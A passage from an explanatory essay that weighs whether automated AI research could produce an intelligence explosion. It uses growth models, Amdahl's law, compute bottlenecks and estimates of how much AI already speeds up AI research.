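These factors multiply to about 3,360, which is just under twelve doublings. Because the factors multiply, each one's share is its portion of those doublings. The factor of 352 accounts for about eight and a half.

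The better balance between model size and data came from correcting a mistake. Developers followed a 2020 rule that favored larger models over more data until a DeepMind team showed in 2022 that the two should grow together. The rule was wrong partly because it was based on experiments that were too small. Correcting it took careful measurement rather than sudden insight, and an AI agent with enough chips might well have done it. The mixture-of-experts design, Clark's other example of a rare idea, saves only about a factor of 2, according to earlier research that Gundlach and colleagues cite. So a single idea accounts for almost three-quarters of the gain.

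The evidence has serious limits. The largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the table assumes that a trend continues for about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM runs. The total also falls short of the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5. Ho and colleagues had previously found that changes in how steeply performance improves with scale hardly mattered, which points the other way. But they were fitting curves to models published by different groups, and Ho considers the newer experiments the most direct evidence on the question. He thinks these experiments show that scale matters to some extent, but he calls the extrapolation "heroic".

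If the estimates are even roughly right, rare ideas matter out of proportion to their number. A machine in 2016 that could make any small improvement but could not come up with the transformer would have missed a factor of 352 of the 3,360-fold gain, leaving a factor of less than 10. This may overstate the loss, though probably not enough to make the transformer a minor idea, because researchers largely stopped improving LSTMs once they had something better, and nobody knows how good LSTMs could have become.

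The same figures support Clark in a different way. Most of the transformer's advantage appeared only when companies built far larger models, which took years of the work he describes. Without that work, the advantage would have been perhaps a factor of 10. The transformer also hasn't needed replacing for nine years, since Anthropic says all of today's leading models are still transformers. So a machine that couldn't have invented the transformer can still spend a long time building better ones.

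The transformer wasn't entirely new, either. Some older networks already used attention, a mechanism that lets a network look back at particular words. The transformer's inventors kept attention and dropped word-by-word reading. In Boden's terms this is partly combinational creativity, but dropping a feature that researchers thought necessary also resembles what Schoenberg did with musical keys. A machine might therefore be able to make the next such advance without a new concept, just by removing something from a familiar design and noticing that the result is better.

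The recent past may not predict the future well. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another AI company, divides the field's history into an age of research from about 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research from 2026. Clark's description fits the age of scaling best. If Sutskever is right, AI learned to do the kind of work Clark describes just as that work was becoming less important. But Sutskever has a stake in this view, since his company is betting on research.

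### A model of self-improvement

Economists have a simple model of how research builds on itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply a version of it to AI, and Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden use the same kind of model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. With slightly different letters, it is

growth rate of S = k × E^λ × S^(−β)

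- S is the level of software. If S doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train an equally good model.
- E is research effort, which includes the work of people and of AI systems.
- λ (lambda) is how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. It is usually lower, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work.
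- β (beta) is how quickly improvements get harder to find. Each time S doubles, the same effort produces growth only 1/2^β times as fast.
- k is a constant that sets the overall speed.

If people do all the research and their number stays the same, growth slows down as S rises. To keep it steady, companies have to keep hiring. But suppose AI does all the research and better software provides proportionately more research effort, so that E rises in step with S. Substituting S for E gives

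growth rate of S = k × S^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, growth speeds up as S rises. If λ is smaller, growth slows down, and if they are equal, it stays the same. The next table gives the time that each doubling of S takes when the first one takes a year:

| Doubling | λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 10.1 months | 14.3 months |
| 3rd | 8.5 months | 17.0 months |
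| 5th | 6.0 months | 24.0 months |
| 10th | 2.5 months | 57.1 months |

In the first case, each doubling takes about 16 percent less time than the one before. Ten doublings take a little over five years, and the formula gives infinitely many within six years and four months. This can't happen, because software can't improve forever, but growth could be extremely fast before it reached a limit. In the second case, ten doublings take almost 25 years.

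In both cases the machines do all the research, including any creative work, but in the second case progress still slows down. So creativity, even if it is necessary for an intelligence explosion, is not enough to cause one. Cunningham and colleagues criticize I. J. Good for overlooking this when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

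### Where creativity could enter

The model has no symbol for creativity, but a lack of creativity could affect the result in at least three ways. These roughly match the three possible senses of "necessary" in the necessity premise.

Creativity may multiply research effort. An uncreative system tries more things that don't work, so it gets less from the same number of hours. Suppose it gets only a tenth as much. With λ at 0.75, growth is slower by a factor of 10^0.75, or about 5.6. In the first column of the table, the first doubling would then take five and a half years instead of one, and the whole explosion would take about 35 years instead of six. But λ would still be greater than β, so growth would still accelerate. This is what Clark means when he says uncreative systems could push themselves forward at a slower rate. He is right that this would be self-improvement, though growth might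 not look explosive for a decade or more.

If a system's research taste improves along with its software, the multiplier also rises, and acceleration becomes easier to achieve. Anthropic suggests that taste may be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as it did with explaining jokes. That is possible, but people can check the explanation of a joke immediately, while it may take months to find out whether a research direction was good. Cunningham and colleagues leave modeling research taste for future work.

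Creativity could also be work that only people can do. Computer scientists have a formula for this, called Amdahl's law. If people must do a fraction h of the work and machines do the rest s times as fast as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which people need 5 to choose its direction. Even if machines finish the other 95 days' work in an instant, the project still takes 5 days, so it can't go more than 20 times as fast:

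| How much faster machines do their part | Speed-up if people must do 5% | Speed-up if people must do 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 100 times | 16.8 | 50.3 |
| 1,000 times | 19.6 | 91.0 |
| Without limit | 20 | 100 |

Anthropic says that even a conservative reading of its evidence implies "compounding acceleration", because setting the direction is such a small part of the work. The table shows that this claim is too strong if people always have to set the direction. A 20-fold speed-up would be extraordinary, but it happens only once. As the overall speed-up approaches that limit, making the machines faster adds less and less, so E no longer rises in step with S and growth eventually slows. The acceleration can continue only if the share of the work that people must do keeps shrinking.

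A company could get past the limit of 20 by hiring more people to choose directions, or by letting its machines begin work on several directions before anyone has chosen one. People might also spend less time on each decision, although they would probably make worse decisions. But new bottlenecks can appear. Anthropic found that once Claude was writing most of the company's code, the people reviewing it couldn't keep up.

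Finally, creativity could determine how far current methods can go. Suppose people have a major idea every eight years, and engineers need all eight years to develop it fully. If machines did the engineering 20 times as fast, they would finish in about five months and then wait more than seven and a half years for the next idea. Progress would come in a burst after each idea, but over several decades AI would advance no faster than before.

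Cunningham and colleagues call such bursts "growth spurts". They point to the same two limits that apply to AlphaEvolve's faster kernel. A program can get only so fast on a given chip, and speeding up one part of a process leaves the other parts as slow as before. They expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, as in making a finished model run more efficiently, and less with designing new kinds of network, where results take many resources to check. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the past gain came from designing new kinds of network.

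### Not enough chips

A shortage of computing power could stop an intelligence explosion however creative the machines were, because AI researchers learn mostly from experiments, which need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and other preliminary work, and 10 percent on the final training of its models. A company with enough chips for 100 large experiments a month couldn't run more of them even if it added a million automated researchers.

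How much this matters depends on whether automated researchers can make up for fewer experiments by thinking more, so that they plan each one more carefully and learn more from it. Otherwise, they would mostly wait for chips. Two of Cunningham's coauthors, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried to measure how well thinking can substitute for experiments from how companies had responded to changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing, but the results were inconclusive.

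A shortage of chips makes creativity more important, because a system that can't run more experiments can speed up only by choosing better ones. Suppose, in the growth model, that the number of experiments stays the same and the value of each one rises in proportion to S^θ, where θ (theta) measures how quickly research taste improves with software. Growth then accelerates only if λ × θ is greater than β. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, θ has to be above two-thirds, so doubling S would have to make the average experiment almost 60 percent more valuable. Nobody knows whether research taste improves anywhere near that quickly.

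Eth and Davidson (2025) reply in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* that better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs. If training a model takes half as much computing as it did last year, the same chips can train twice as many. This is a good answer if small experiments are enough. But if the advantages of the best ideas appear only at large scale, researchers have to test them at that scale, which grows as the leading models do. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

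Small experiments can also make a good idea look bad. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm could do worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale. An agent that tests each idea for half an hour on a small model would reject such an algorithm. It would probably have kept the transformer, which already had a clear advantage in small experiments, but the next major idea may not have one.

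Gundlach's results also suggest that past software progress depended on buying more chips. A lab that had discovered nothing since the transformer but had kept building larger models would have seen its advantage over LSTMs grow every year, even though comparing its models with earlier transformers would have shown no progress in its algorithms. Ho therefore thinks that most models of an intelligence explosion overestimate how much research effort contributes to progress. He now considers an explosion driven by software alone less likely than he used to, but he still gives about a 15 percent chance that software would improve 100,000-fold within a year if AI research were automated.

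More capable AI earns more money, which companies can spend on chips, and this could relieve the shortage. But factories and power stations take much longer to build than software takes to rewrite, so this feedback would be slower. A lack of training data could also slow progress, although Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that it wouldn't stop an explosion from accelerating.

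### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

So far the model has assumed that research effort rises in step with software. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, tried to test this assumption. In September 2026 they published an estimate of whether AI already helps AI research enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips.

They break the feedback into three links:

1. Research effort improves software. Software efficiency has tripled each year, on an estimate from 2024, and research staff and chips have each grown about threefold a year. So software has grown about as fast as the effort that went into it. In the growth model, this means that λ and β are about equal.
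2. Better software makes models more capable. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.
3. More capable models add to research effort. Here they have almost no direct evidence.

They therefore work backward to find how strong the third link would have to be, and conclude that each extra point on the index must increase research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

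To see whether it does, they look at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, the staff would have had to become about nine times as productive.

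Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough. They think the fourfold figure is too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. It also measures only people's productivity, and research needs other things besides people. Both points suggest that the true figure is below 9 percent.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4. The gain would be about 6 percent per point at first and then 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues have no data showing whether this happened, but they think the effect is growing. They mention OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months.

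The threshold is just as uncertain. If software efficiency improves 10-fold a year, as Ho guesses, and research inputs still grow threefold, then λ is about twice β and the threshold falls to between 7 and 8 percent. The feedback would then already be strong enough. But if much of the 10-fold gain comes from building bigger models, less of it is due to research and the threshold goes back up. The calculation is useful mostly for identifying what needs to be measured. Because its answer changes with one disputed number, it is weak evidence that an acceleration hasn't begun.

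Forecasters disagree as well. In a survey that METR, an organization that tests AI systems, published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that growth in effective computing power (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median for superforecasters, who have unusually good records at prediction, was 8 percent. Clark is much more confident about a related event, giving a chance of 60 percent or more that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that "if anything, the speed will accelerate further".

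These predictions differ because systems could build their own successors even if each generation took longer than the last, as in the second column of the doubling table. Clark's forecast also depends partly on models becoming creative enough to replace human researchers in finding new directions, which he thinks may happen if current trends continue. His later comments on the shadow evaluations suggest he takes the possibility of a delay seriously.

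Cunningham and colleagues think that AI progress could accelerate in some abilities before others. Agents might become very good at improving algorithms, as measured by benchmarks, without producing the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in unfamiliar situations or develop vision and taste. AI would then advance quickly in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, and slowly elsewhere. They add that agents searching for higher scores might find such a breakthrough anyway. For instance, a method that let models learn from far fewer examples would probably raise many scores at once, and an agent could keep it for that reason alone.
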